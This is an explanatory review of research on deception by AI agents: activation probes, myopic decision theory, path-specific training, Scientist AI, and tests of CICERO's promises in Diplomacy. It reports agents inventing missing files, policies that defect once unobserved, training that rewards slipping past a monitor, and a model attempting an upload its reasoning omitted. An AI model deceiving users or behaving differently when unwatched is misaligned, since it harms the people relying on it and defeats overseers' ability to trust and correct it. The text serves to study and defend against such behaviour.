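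Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, looked for signs of deception before it happened. They gave an agent based on Qwen3-14B tasks it could not properly complete, for instance because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The agent either reported the problem or covered it up, for example by inventing the file. They trained a detector on activations from 1,500 runs and tested it on 500 new ones, half of them deceptive. In the test, the detector used only activations from before the agent committed to either course.

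The detector rated a deceptive run as more suspicious than an honest one about 89% of the time. It did equally well when Li and colleagues left out the seven steps before the decisive one. Detectors did no better than chance (51%) with only the first step of a run, but they reached 80% after ten steps.

Li and colleagues also shifted the activations of the runs their detector flagged toward those typical of honest runs. Deceptive outcomes fell from 50% to 27% of all runs. Of the 216 deceptive runs they altered, 121 became honest. The detector had also flagged 48 honest runs by mistake, and 13 of those were no longer honest after the change.

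*Internal-state probes read the situation, not the action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, June 2026) presents the opposing case and reports three negative results. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, probes mostly track the prompt or what has happened so far, not the action the model is planning. A probe may recognize a situation that often ends in deception without showing whether the model will deceive this time.

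This could be true of the detector that Li and colleagues built. They ran the model with almost no randomness, so the same scenario should normally end the same way, and the detector could do well by recognizing scenarios. They did discourage it from relying on the type of task, and its failure at the first step suggests that it was not simply relying on the instructions. But it may still have relied on what happened afterwards, such as a series of failed attempts. A better test would restart many runs from the same point with some randomness and check whether the detector predicts which ones will end in deception.

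The successful intervention is evidence that the activations affect behaviour, but not that they contain a plan to deceive. Making the agent generally more likely to admit failure would have had a similar effect. Li and colleagues note that their labels describe behaviour, not intent, and that they tested only one family of models. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always go together.

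Some agents may mislead people without any internal conflict. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a model that conceals its hostility (the "liar") with one that has learned to see its harmful behaviour as justified (the "fanatic"). One probe detected the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic 33%, and another detected the liar 100% of the time and the fanatic 0%. The fanatic had not learned to hide anything, but its rationalizations lacked the signal of conflict that the probes relied on.

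Even an accurate probe produces many false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 83% of deceptive runs and 83% of honest ones, close to the average accuracy Li and colleagues reached seven steps ahead. If 50 runs in 1,000 are deceptive, it flags about 42 of them along with about 162 honest ones, so only about one alarm in five is correct. That may be good enough to choose which runs a person should examine, but it cannot support a claim that the agent is unable to deceive. *AgentDecept* (2026) also cites critiques that warn against treating a probe's score as direct access to a model's beliefs.

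### When record and action must match

A match between record and action is guaranteed when the agent computes the action from the record and from nothing else. If *r* is the record and *f* is a fixed procedure, the action is

*a* = *f*(*r*)

If a procedure *f* chooses the agent's action from the record *r* alone, anyone who has both can work out what the agent will do. If the procedure has another input *z*, such as a private memory or a message that arrived later, the action is *f*(*r*, *z*), and two agents with identical records can act differently. An evaluator can look for such an input by holding the record fixed, varying everything else, and checking that the action never changes.

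People also have to be able to follow the procedure. Haryanto wants the planner to be "a pure function" of its instructions and the current state of the world, so that it cannot act on undeclared goals. This excludes goals stored in a private memory, but the planner is a language model, and its trained parameters could contain a preference for one supplier. It would then favour that supplier every time, and an auditor could reproduce each decision exactly without finding the reason in the record.

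| How the agent acts | What the record guarantees | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A program carries out the recorded order | What the agent will do | Why the planner chose the order |
| A published formula sets a price from the recorded offers | The price and how the agent reached it | Whether the recorded offers are correct |
| A network reads a plan in words and acts on it | Nothing for certain | Whatever else affects the network |
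| A language model writes a program, and a computer runs it | How the program produces the answer | Why the model wrote that program |

The last row describes Faithful CoT, a method Young mentions as faithful by construction. A language model translates a question into code, and running the code produces the answer. A misleading hint could still affect which code the model writes, and the method works only for questions that can be expressed as code.

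CICERO belongs in the first row. Its orders were guaranteed to match its final intent, but the reasons for those orders lay in neural networks that estimated scores and predicted the other players' moves.

A developer can extend the guarantee to the agent's reasons by replacing the networks with a formula, but the agent can then respond only to information that the record has a field for. For example, a program that prices a used bicycle by formula cannot give a discount to a buyer who offers to collect it tonight unless someone has added a field for the collection date.

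## Designs that take away the reason to mislead

An architectural constraint does not change the agent's goal. CICERO gained whenever a neighbour left a city undefended, so its value filter favoured messages that had this effect. An agent with nothing to gain from other people's beliefs would have no use for such a filter. It also could not meet the three conditions for deception that Sahbane and colleagues use.

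To remove what an agent gains by deceiving, researchers have tried changing how it decides, changing what its training rewards, and building a system that predicts events without preferring any of them.

### Deciding as if nobody will react

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, modifies causal decision theory (CDT), in which an agent uses a diagram of what causes what to pick the action with the best expected consequences. Under "Lonely" CDT, or LCDT, the agent first finds every path in the diagram from its own choice to another agent's choice, or to a later choice of its own, and cuts the last arrow on each path. It then decides as if its action could not affect any of those choices.

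Suppose a program is selling a car with faulty brakes, and can describe the brakes as sound or faulty. Two paths lead from its message to its reward:

- message → buyer's decision → price → reward
- message → match with the inspection log → reward

The buyer will pay 5,000 euros after "sound" and 4,000 after "faulty". The developer also gives the agent a reward worth 10 euros if its message matches the log. A CDT agent expects 5,000 euros from lying and 4,010 from telling the truth, so it lies. An LCDT agent removes the causal arrow from its message to the buyer's decision. It still needs to estimate the price, so it uses a fixed guess about what it will write, say a 60% chance of "sound". It therefore expects a price of 0.6 × 5,000 + 0.4 × 4,000 = 4,600 euros whatever it writes. With the reward, telling the truth is worth 4,610 euros and lying is worth 4,600, so it tells the truth.

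Without the extra 10 euros, the agent would rate the two messages equally. LCDT removes the agent's reason to lie but gives it no reason to be truthful, so the developer has to supply a reason that does not depend on the buyer.

The post is mainly concerned with agents that behave well only while someone is watching. In one of its test problems, an agent must cooperate or defect without knowing whether it is in training, where an overseer is watching, or in deployment. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game. Cooperating in training earns nothing but takes the agent to deployment, where defecting earns 4. With one step of each kind and nothing for cooperating at the end, an agent that defects with probability *d* earns on average

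*d* + 4*d*(1 − *d*) = 5*d* − 4*d*²

This is highest when *d* is 5/8, so the best policy gets through training undetected three times in eight. An LCDT agent assumes that its action in training cannot affect the overseer, so it considers only the deployment payoff and always defects. The post counts this as a success because developers see the defection during training and can correct it.

Taking away the reason to mislead therefore does not guarantee good behaviour. In the comments, a defender of LCDT accepts that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free disk space, because it assumes that its future self will act the same whether or not it does so. But it would also do this in training, where the developers would notice.

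### Where LCDT leaves room to mislead

LCDT works only if the program's diagram labels people as agents. If the program modelled the buyer as a mass of neurons, none of which makes a decision, it would find no arrow to cut and would lie as readily as a CDT agent. The post suggests that language models may label people as agents by default, because they learn from text full of agents. Developers might also teach the model the human habit of seeing agents almost everywhere. Both are plausible, but neither guarantees that the model will label people as agents.

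An LCDT agent could still mislead people even if its labels are correct. One commenter imagines a person who is about to press one of two buttons. The agent can swap the wiring, so that button A does what B used to do. This does not influence which button the person presses, but the person is now wrong about what the button does. The reply is that the agent would not bother to hide the rewiring, since it assumes that hiding it could not affect the person's choice, so developers could catch the trick in training. The commenter points out, however, that this would correct only the tricks people notice.

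The cut can also make the agent's picture of the world inconsistent. If the agent burns someone's kite, it must still assume that the owner is as likely to fly it as before. Defenders of LCDT accept this because the agent can still score every action, and because it makes the cut only when deciding, so it can still learn how people really respond. But the scores may be a poor guide to action. The agent could also do people great harm for a tiny gain, because it treats whatever happens through their decisions as beyond its influence.

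The same assumption rules out most cooperation. The post concedes that an LCDT agent "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it". If a person decides its rewards, every action looks equally good to the agent.

The post therefore proposes to use LCDT agents mainly as imitators, preferably of HCH, a hypothetical arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of herself, who can consult further copies. An imitator predicts what some person or system would do and does the same, which requires no influence over anyone. But an agent that imitates a dishonest car dealer will say that faulty brakes are sound. The post's defenders reply that the imitator would at least have no reason to hide its internal workings, which might make it easier to inspect, though that would help the developer more than the buyer.

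An LCDT agent may also have trouble imitating people, which one defender called "a real concern". An accurate simulation of a person may itself count as an agent. The LCDT agent would then assume that it could not influence that part of its own calculation, and might run the simulation badly. The post works through its test problems only on paper and offers only suggestions for building such an agent.

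### Training without reward for influence

A path-specific objective makes a similar cut during training. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect an agent's actions, the state of the world and the agent's reward. An agent may have an incentive to control some part of the world if a path runs from its action through that part to its reward. Developers label the parts that the agent should have no incentive to control as "delicate" and train it without the reward that passes through them. To prevent deception, they can treat the receiver's decision as delicate, because the receiver's beliefs affect the reward through that decision.

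Let *U*(*a*, *t*) be the agent's reward when it takes action *a* and the receiver responds with *t*. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average value of

*U*(*a*, *t*(*a*))

where *t*(*a*) is the receiver's response to *a*. Path-specific training replaces this with

*U*(*a*, *t*₀)

where *t*₀ comes from a fixed distribution that does not depend on *a*.

Sahbane and colleagues tried this in their war game, in which a player gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits its type. Suppose the opponent holds back with probability *h* under the fixed distribution. A weak player then expects 2*h* points from defending and 2*h* + 1 from retreating, so it retreats. A strong player expects 2*h* + 1 from defending and 2*h* from retreating, so it defends. The agent learned this honest policy instead of always defending.

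Their other game shows a drawback of the method. The sender sees a number, which is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and sends a message to a receiver, who bets on the number. Usually the sender gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more if the receiver bets on the next number up (0 if the true number is 2). An ordinary sender learns to lie in those cases and tell the truth in the other nine out of ten, and the receiver still does best to believe it.

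With a path-specific objective, the sender learns nothing, because all of its reward depends on the receiver's bet. Its messages are therefore useless, and the receiver can only guess.

Sahbane and colleagues compared this with a method called shielding. Their program starts with a policy known to be honest and switches to a higher-scoring one only if their automatic check finds no deception. The percentages in the table follow from the rules of the betting game:

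| Training | Does the sender deceive? | How often the receiver bets correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 90% |
| Path-specific | No | 33% |
| Shielding | No | 100% |

The receiver does much better with the sender that sometimes lies than with the one that has no reason to. Shielding does best, but the sender still has a reason to lie, and shielding relies on the check, which is practical only in small games. Both games last a single move and the receiver's policy never changes, so the results are a proof of concept.

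Path-specific training has the same weakness as LCDT. It makes an agent indifferent to what the receiver believes, but does not ensure that the agent is informative. The weak player in the war game was honest because retreating earned it a point directly. If defending earned that point instead, the player would always defend, and its opponent would be as wrong about it as before. This would not meet the three conditions for deception, since the player would defend whatever the opponent did, but the opponent would still be worse off.

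Developers can also leave the agent's influence intact and try to remove the benefit of deceiving. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) trains an agent to maximize its reward while a monitor tries to reduce what it gains by deceiving. The experiments used language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In a role-playing task, the method reduced deception 26.0% more than the best alternative. It also beat the best alternatives at completing tasks without deception, by 15.3% in a search task and 39.8% in a shopping task.

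These agents kept more of their usefulness than the path-specific sender, but they have a reason to mislead wherever the monitor is weak. Suppose an agent gains 10 points from each deception but loses 30 if the monitor catches it. On average, the agent loses 5 points per deception if the monitor catches half of them, but gains 4 if it catches a fifth. This kind of training can therefore reward an agent for getting better at avoiding the monitor.

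### A predictor with nothing to gain

Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues first proposed in 2025, is a design for a system that estimates probabilities and has no preference about what happens. Its central component is a predictor that answers questions such as "How likely is it that these brakes are faulty?" LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts it with today's assistants. Developers train assistants to please users, which gives a model preferences about the effects of its answers.

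The design changes the data as well as the reward. If a seller advertises "The brakes are sound", the developers record that the seller wrote this on a certain date. That record is true even if the brakes are faulty. Sound brakes are one possible explanation for the advertisement, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the brakes are sound. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Scientist AI* that a large number of web pages claiming that the Earth is flat would teach such a system about the people who write them. An ordinary language model would learn to make the claim itself.

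The other requirement is consequence invariance, which means that the consequences of a prediction must not affect training. Developers score the predictor on how well it explains a fixed set of evidence and must not reward it for satisfying users. They also must not test several versions with customers and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, because that could favour a version that makes its own forecasts come true.

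Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, express this as a symmetry. Training must treat a predictor the same way after any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all starting probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. A reward for making tomorrow's coin land heads would break the symmetry. They prove that the ideal answers, those given by Bayes's rule and the evidence, satisfy it, but they say it is hard to confirm from a system's behaviour that its training satisfied it.

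If training meets these requirements, it gives the predictor no incentive to mislead, because it never favors one answer over another because of its effects. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest, although they may be wrong if the evidence is limited or the computation is insufficient.

### How strong the guarantee is

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. For Bengio and colleagues, a predictor is dangerous if using it would raise the risk of a specified harm beyond a set limit, even with a guardrail that blocks risky answers. They prove that

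probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Finding *R* requires grouping untrained predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

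The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that *C* and *R* are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, for serious harm to occur, a predictor supervising a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. A neural network's errors are unlikely to be independent, since a single learned tendency to underestimate the risk to lonely users could cause thousands of errors.

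They expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. But nobody can directly compute either number in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute a claim that *R* is small, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

The theorem also covers only coordinated harm, so it barely applies to everyday deception such as a single misleading answer about a car's brakes. Bengio and colleagues add that the network might have beliefs it cannot put into words, so they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

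### When a prediction changes the outcome

Suppose a predictor publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If the figure is low, customers stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If it is high, they withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. Either "10%" or "99%" would be correct if published.

A common way to score forecasts is by squared error, which averages *p*(1 − *p*) for a correct forecast *p*. This is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and about 0.01 for the 99% forecast, so a predictor rewarded for its accuracy after the event would do better to publish 99% and ruin the bank. The forecast would be correct, but it would mislead customers who took it to mean that the bank had been in trouble all along. Ward and colleagues' examples of incentives to deceive likewise include an AI system that deceives a human as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions.

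Consequence invariance removes this incentive, because whether the bank fails cannot affect the current round of training. Developers may add the outcome to the evidence for a later predictor, but only as one more fact to explain. They also train the predictor to estimate how likely the bank would be to fail if the published figure were *q*. The predictor can then report that either 10% or 99% would be correct if published, without favouring either. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring the accuracy of these conditional estimates remains an open problem.

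Something still has to choose which figure to publish. Bengio and colleagues give this choice to the surrounding program, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the figure with the lower predicted risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the least certain prediction. If that means the figure closest to 50%, both rules select 10%. But if the two correct figures were 1% and 80%, the rule that ignores consequences would select 80% and probably sink the bank. The harm-based rule would select 1% and save the bank, but it would be choosing what customers believe in order to affect what happens. Unlike a hidden motive, though, it is a rule that anyone can read and object to.

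### An agent built around the predictor

The predictor cannot sell a car by itself. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a separate program, called a scaffold, that would receive a goal, make a plan and propose actions, such as installing a software patch. A scaffold for selling cars could use the predictor to estimate how likely the buyer is to pay the full price after each possible message, then send the message most likely to get that price. Every prediction could be honest while the agent as a whole deceived the buyer. CICERO's value filter used predictions in much the same way.

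To address this, Bengio and colleagues would also use the predictor as a guardrail. It estimates how much an action would raise the risk of a specified harm compared with a safe alternative, such as doing nothing, and the system blocks the action if the increase is too large. In the car example, the developer could specify the harm as "the buyer pays while holding a false belief about the brakes". The guardrail could then catch true but misleading messages, which a comparison with the inspection log would miss.

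A scaffold that tries thousands of messages to find ones that sell will tend to find those whose harm the predictor underestimates or the developer's definition of harm leaves out. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition able to withstand such a search would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

If the guardrail withholds mostly alarming forecasts, its silence can mislead users, as the car seller's did. The system could tell users whenever it withholds an answer, but that might itself alarm them.

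LawZero says its safety case does not cover larger agents built on the predictor, although its current research is about such agents. *AI Safety* recommends adding checks that are at least partly independent of the predictor. There is no complete system to test yet. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting the training data must achieve but do not provide a finished method. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will first serve as a guardrail for other AI systems.

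### What each design needs and gives up

| Design | What must be true of its training | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| LCDT | The agent learns to decide by this rule, and to label everyone who makes decisions as an agent | Requests, teaching, and any plan that works through other people's decisions |
| Path-specific objective | Developers have the right causal diagram and block all reward that passes through the receiver's decision | Learning to persuade, teach or coordinate |
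| Scientist AI | The predictor comes close to the ideal answers, and the effects of its predictions never influence its training or selection | Acting by itself, and seeking out new evidence |

LCDT is the hardest to train for, because developers would have to confirm how a network makes decisions, and its behaviour alone may not show this. A path-specific objective is easier to apply, since developers control the reward. But if they start with a language model trained on human text, it may already have habits of persuasion that the new objective neither rewards nor removes. Fornasiere and colleagues avoid this by starting the predictor from random values, so they can't build on existing language models and have to develop comparable abilities with a method that nobody has yet shown to work at that scale.

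How much the lost usefulness matters depends on the job. A backup program doesn't need to persuade anyone, so its developer can reward it for matching the log and ignore how the reader reacts. A tutoring program has to change what a student believes. With LCDT or a path-specific objective, it would have no incentive to choose explanations that the student would understand. A scaffold could use the predictor to find explanations that work, but that would make it an agent with a goal for the student's beliefs, and it would need a guardrail to ensure those beliefs were true.

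## Testing an agent for deception

A finished agent may not behave as its designers intended, so someone has to test it. Suppose an agent playing Germany in Diplomacy tells England that its fleet will move to Sweden. An evaluator can do four things:

1. Compare the statement with the later action. If the fleet goes elsewhere, Germany has broken a commitment, though the evaluator doesn't yet know why.
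2. Compare the statement with the plan in the agent's log. This shows whether the statement was already false when Germany made it.
3. Ask England, before and after the message, where it expects the fleet to go. This shows whether the message left England with a false belief.
4. Change Germany's plan, or England's ability to react, and see whether the message changes. This shows whether the message depends on the plan, and whether the agent chose it for its effect on England.

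The first comparison is the easiest because it needs only a transcript and the moves. Checking the three conditions that Sahbane and colleagues use also requires the other three tests, because those conditions concern what the sender believed, what the receiver came to believe and why the sender acted.

### Comparing statements with actions

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports the fullest published test of an agent with an architectural constraint. The test consisted of 24 games of Diplomacy, each with two to four people and with copies of CICERO in the remaining seats. Across all the games, people filled 69 seats and CICERO filled 99. The games took over 200 human-player hours and produced 27,665 messages, 20,270 of them from CICERO. The human players knew they would face a program. They marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true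 or a lie.

To compare messages with moves, the researchers first had to work out which moves a message promised. In one example, England tells Germany that it can take St Petersburg if it gets to Sweden, and adds "I will support you there." England doesn't say which unit will support Germany. A reader has to see from the map that England has a fleet in Norway and that a German fleet could move from the Skagerrak to Sweden.

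Annotators translated 8,878 remarks from earlier games into abstract meaning representation, a notation that states who does what to what. About half of the remarks contained no move. The researchers then trained a program, called a parser, to do the translation. Its agreement with the annotators rose from 22.8 to 66.6 on a standard scale from 0 to 100.

The parser's output allowed two measurements:

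- **Broken commitment:** a player promises a move, or agrees to one that someone else proposes, and the move is not among the orders the player submits.
- **Persuasion:** a player suggests a move to another, who did not plan it before the conversation but then orders it.

To measure persuasion, the researchers had to know what each player planned before talking. People entered their planned orders at the start of each round, and the researchers took CICERO's from its logged intents.

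| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate | Attempts at persuasion that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| People to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By this measure, CICERO broke its word to people about half as often per message as people broke theirs to each other. It tried to persuade in about 8% of messages, the same rate as people, but people followed its suggestions half as often as they followed another person's.

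The counts contain many errors. Experts checked about 4,800 messages, in which the detector had found 39 broken commitments. Only 20 of these were real, and it had missed 8 others, so its precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) was 0.51 and its recall (the share of real cases that are flagged) was 0.71. The comparison between CICERO and people is sound only if the parser makes similar mistakes with both. The parser sometimes invents a move when a player just answers "Sure". If people give such answers more often than CICERO does, this error accounts for some of the difference.

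### A low rate and real betrayals

Critics have found betrayals in CICERO's transcripts, such as its broken promise to defend England. These betrayals are compatible with a low rate of broken commitments, partly because the rate is per message and CICERO sent about 205 messages per seat in each game, compared with 107 for people. Per seat, CICERO broke 1.3 commitments in a game, about as many as the 1.4 that people broke.

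The measure also covers only promises about particular moves. In one exchange, Turkey proposed an alliance and Italy answered, "Of course!", and said it was open to working against Austria. The detector can't catch a false answer like this, because it contains no order that Italy could fail to give. The detector looks back only one message, so it also misses agreements that players reach over a longer conversation.

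CICERO may also have had less need to betray anyone, since it won 20 of the 24 games. In a separate set of 180 games between copies of CICERO, three of the seven copies could communicate. The most useful form of communication gained about 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. A program that wins through tactics can keep most of its promises and still win, and a weaker player under the same constraints might break more of them.

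An agent can be "less deceptive than humans" on average and still betray someone in every game, so the comparison does not support the claim that an agent *cannot* deceive.

### Counting lies between people

The human players marked 318 of their own 7,395 messages as lies, or 4.3%. CICERO could not be asked to mark its messages, so it has no comparable figure. People marked 273 of their messages to CICERO as lies (5.3%) and 45 of their messages to each other (2.0%). The researchers suggest that people lied more to CICERO because they believed it did not hold grudges.

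Lies and broken commitments hardly overlap. In a sample from four games, senders marked 75 messages as lies, and experts confirmed only 3 of them. The experts also identified 13 deceptive messages that the senders had not marked as lies. Some of those senders probably meant what they wrote and later changed their minds. An evaluator who counts only broken promises will therefore miss most of what people themselves call lying.

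In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues collected 12 games played only by people, which provide a comparison. Players marked 842 of the 17,289 messages (4.9%) as lies. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues later sorted these lies by type in *Should I Trust You?* (2025). Only 286, about a third, were about moves. Others included false excuses, pretended loyalty and withheld information. The lies about moves make up 1.7% of all messages, close to the 1.5% rate of broken commitments between people in the games with CICERO.

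CICERO's 0.8% is thus best compared with about 1.5%, not with the 4.9%. No one has measured how often CICERO did the things that made up the other two thirds of human lies, which would include its excuse about being on the phone with its girlfriend.

### Comparing statements with logged plans

A log can show whether a promise was false from the start or the agent dropped it later. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* counts both as deception, because even a sincere promise can lead the other player to support a move that the agent never makes.

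The researchers recorded 2,632 sets of CICERO's planned orders and used them to measure persuasion. CICERO broke 53 commitments to people, and the same records could show which of these contradicted its plan when it made them. Meta's experts had compared CICERO's messages with its plans in 126 selected positions, which shows how often the two matched but not how often CICERO kept its commitments.

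Testers often have to use a language-model agent's written reasoning as evidence of its plan. Xiao and colleagues accept only the original reasoning as direct evidence, not a summary or a later explanation. They record a case as inconclusive rather than honest if the provider hides the original. They also advise developers not to train a model directly against the reasoning they use as evidence, because the model may learn to obscure it.

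Even an agent's original reasoning can be wrong about what the agent is doing. Xiao and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Cohere on a defensive security task. The model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload something to an outside address, although its reasoning described answering without any tools. An evaluator who compared only the reasoning with the final message would have missed the attempted upload. Activation probes can add evidence about such cases, but they also have weaknesses.

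### Asking receivers what they believe

Neither comparison shows whether anyone believed the message. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* explains that measuring deception in the full sense would require estimating a player's beliefs before and after the message, and leaves this to future work.

Its players did judge whether each message was a lie, which is a partial substitute. They suspected 14.4% of CICERO's messages and 7.1% of those from other people, although CICERO broke fewer commitments per message. Of the 162 messages from other people that they marked as lies, only 5 were among the 45 that the senders had marked as lies. Receivers' suspicions are therefore a poor measure of a sender's behavior, and asking receivers what they expect to happen would be more useful.

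Suppose an agent is about to attack a neighbour in 100 of 400 test positions. Neighbours who see only the board estimate the chance of an attack at 25% on average, which is correct. After they read the agent's messages, their average estimate falls to 15%. If they interpreted the messages correctly, their estimates would rise in some positions and fall in others, but the average over all 400 should stay at 25%. The fall means that the messages, or the way the neighbours read them, made them too trusting.

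An agent may be deceptive even if its messages leave the neighbours' average estimate unchanged. The messages might reassure the victims, lowering the estimate to 20% in the 100 positions with an attack, while raising it to about 27% in the other 300, which still averages 25%. An evaluator should therefore look separately at the positions where the truth is bad news for the receiver.

The question can influence the answer, because a player who hears "How likely is an attack from Austria?" may start to watch Austria. A tester can get around this by giving the same position to two groups and showing the message to only one of them. Cost is a harder problem to solve, because a test of beliefs needs many more positions than 24 games contain, and the players in the games with CICERO received at least $70 each per game, or more than $4,800 for the 69 seats.

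### Changing the plan or the receiver

CICERO's plan is easy to change because its language model receives the intent as an input. An evaluator can keep the board and the conversation the same, replace an attack on Brest with a peaceful move, and regenerate the messages. If France would get much the same friendly message either way, the message gives it no information about the attack. That may be harmless if the message is small talk, but it matters if France takes friendliness as a sign of peace.

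Changing how the receiver responds tests why the agent sends a message. An agent that reassures a neighbour in order to influence it should stop once the neighbour ignores its messages. A language model's output is partly random, so a single rerun is weak evidence. Suppose an agent that plans to attack sends a reassuring message in 40 of 100 runs when the neighbour can react, and in 30 of 100 when it can't. The standard error of the difference is about 6.7 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. With 400 runs in each condition and the same percentages, the standard error falls to about 3.4 points, and the gap is unlikely to be chance.

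Xiao and colleagues propose testing for deception with two methods from software testing. Mutation testing changes the wording of a question or the pressure in the situation. Metamorphic testing specifies in advance whether the agent's claim should change as a result. For example, if a user mentions that he is in a hurry, the agent should not change its report of how many tests failed. A changed claim is only possibly dishonest, because the agent's judgement may have changed too.

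Testers would also vary the software around the agent, such as how it stores a failed result before the agent writes its report. If the report omits the failure only when the software has shortened the record, the fault probably lies in the software. This check is useful for state-derived messages.

### Bait, switch and edge

An evaluator often can't rerun the sender, particularly when the sender is a person. Wongkamjan and colleagues instead calculate whether a proposal would suit a deceiver, using the part of CICERO that estimates how well each player will do after a given set of moves.

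In their example, Austria and Italy are allies. Austria writes that Turkey is about to attack Serbia and asks Italy to support its army there. In fact, Austria wants to take Trieste from Italy. If Italy refuses, its best alternative is to attack Vienna. Let *u* be a player's estimated result, with Italy's move first and Austria's second. The three scores are:

- **Bait**, what Italy gains by agreeing if Austria keeps its word: *u*(Italy; support, hold) − *u*(Italy; attack Vienna, hold) ≈ 0.054
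- **Switch**, what Italy loses if it agrees and Austria betrays it: *u*(Italy; support, hold) − *u*(Italy; support, attack Trieste) ≈ 0.102
- **Edge**, what a treacherous Austria gains from Italy's agreement: *u*(Austria; support, attack Trieste) − *u*(Austria; attack Vienna, attack Trieste) ≈ 0.011

All three values are positive. Italy has a reason to accept, it would lose nearly twice what it hoped to gain if betrayed, and Austria benefits from the deception. If Italy agrees and Austria attacks, Italy ends up 0.048 below what it would have had if it had attacked Vienna while Austria held still.

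The three scores measure the opportunity to deceive rather than the intention, so an honest proposal can also have a high switch score, because breaking a valuable promise usually harms the player who received it. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore give the scores and the text of the message to a classifier, which they trained on messages from the 2020 games. They tested it on 1,000 other messages from those games, 80 of which were lies.

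| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with bait, switch and edge | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| The same, with hand-corrected translations into moves | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| The same, only on messages that propose moves | 0.868 | 0.413 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judging each message directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| The players who received the messages | 0.252 | 0.203 |

The classifier flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. Its one false alarm was a German promise not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre. Germany could have gained in the short term by breaking the promise, but kept it. Of the 61 lies the classifier missed, 41 contained no explicit moves and 20 had translation errors. The language model, a small one from 2024, flagged nearly half of all messages. A current model would probably do better.

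Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran the classifier on messages from a much larger collection of games involving both people and CICERO. It flagged 1.4% of the messages, and human reviewers who compared the promises with the final orders agreed with it in 72.7% of cases.

A detector with high precision and low recall is useful to a player who wants a warning before accepting an offer, because its warnings are usually right. It is much less useful for showing that an agent is honest, because an agent that is never flagged may still have told several lies of the kind the detector misses three times out of four.

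### How much a clean result shows

Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent trials with a perfect detector and finds no deception. If the agent deceives with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

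The agent could therefore deceive in almost 1% of cases, or about 100 times in 10,000 messages. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of trials:

| Trials without deception | Highest rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 24 | 12% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An imperfect detector raises the upper limit on how often the agent could be deceiving. If the detector catches 71% of cases, as the detector of broken commitments did, 300 trials with no detected deception are consistent with a deception rate of up to 1.4%. If it catches 23.8%, the limit rises to 4.2%.

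The trials also have to be independent, and messages from the same game are not. An agent that has decided to betray an ally may send ten misleading messages in a row, while one in a good alliance may send none all game. If deception varies by game rather than by message, 24 games without deception count as only 24 trials, even if they contain thousands of messages.

Finally, the trials have to resemble the situations in which people will use the agent. The Diplomacy agent that Kramár and colleagues tuned to exploit punishers kept at least 99.7% of its contracts and broke the rest when it mattered most. If it broke 0.3%, an evaluator who checked 300 contracts at random would find no broken ones about 41% of the time. Checking 300 contracts from late in the game, when the agent's opponents could no longer retaliate, would be far more likely to reveal a broken one.

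Xiao and colleagues similarly conclude that finding no honesty bugs in software does not by itself justify deploying it. The developer also has to show that the tests covered the right situations and disclose how many cases remained inconclusive.

### Agents that suspect a test

All these calculations assume that an agent behaves the same in a test as in ordinary use. This was reasonable for CICERO, whose test games were ordinary games of Diplomacy. It is much less reasonable for recent language models, which often notice that a situation looks artificial.

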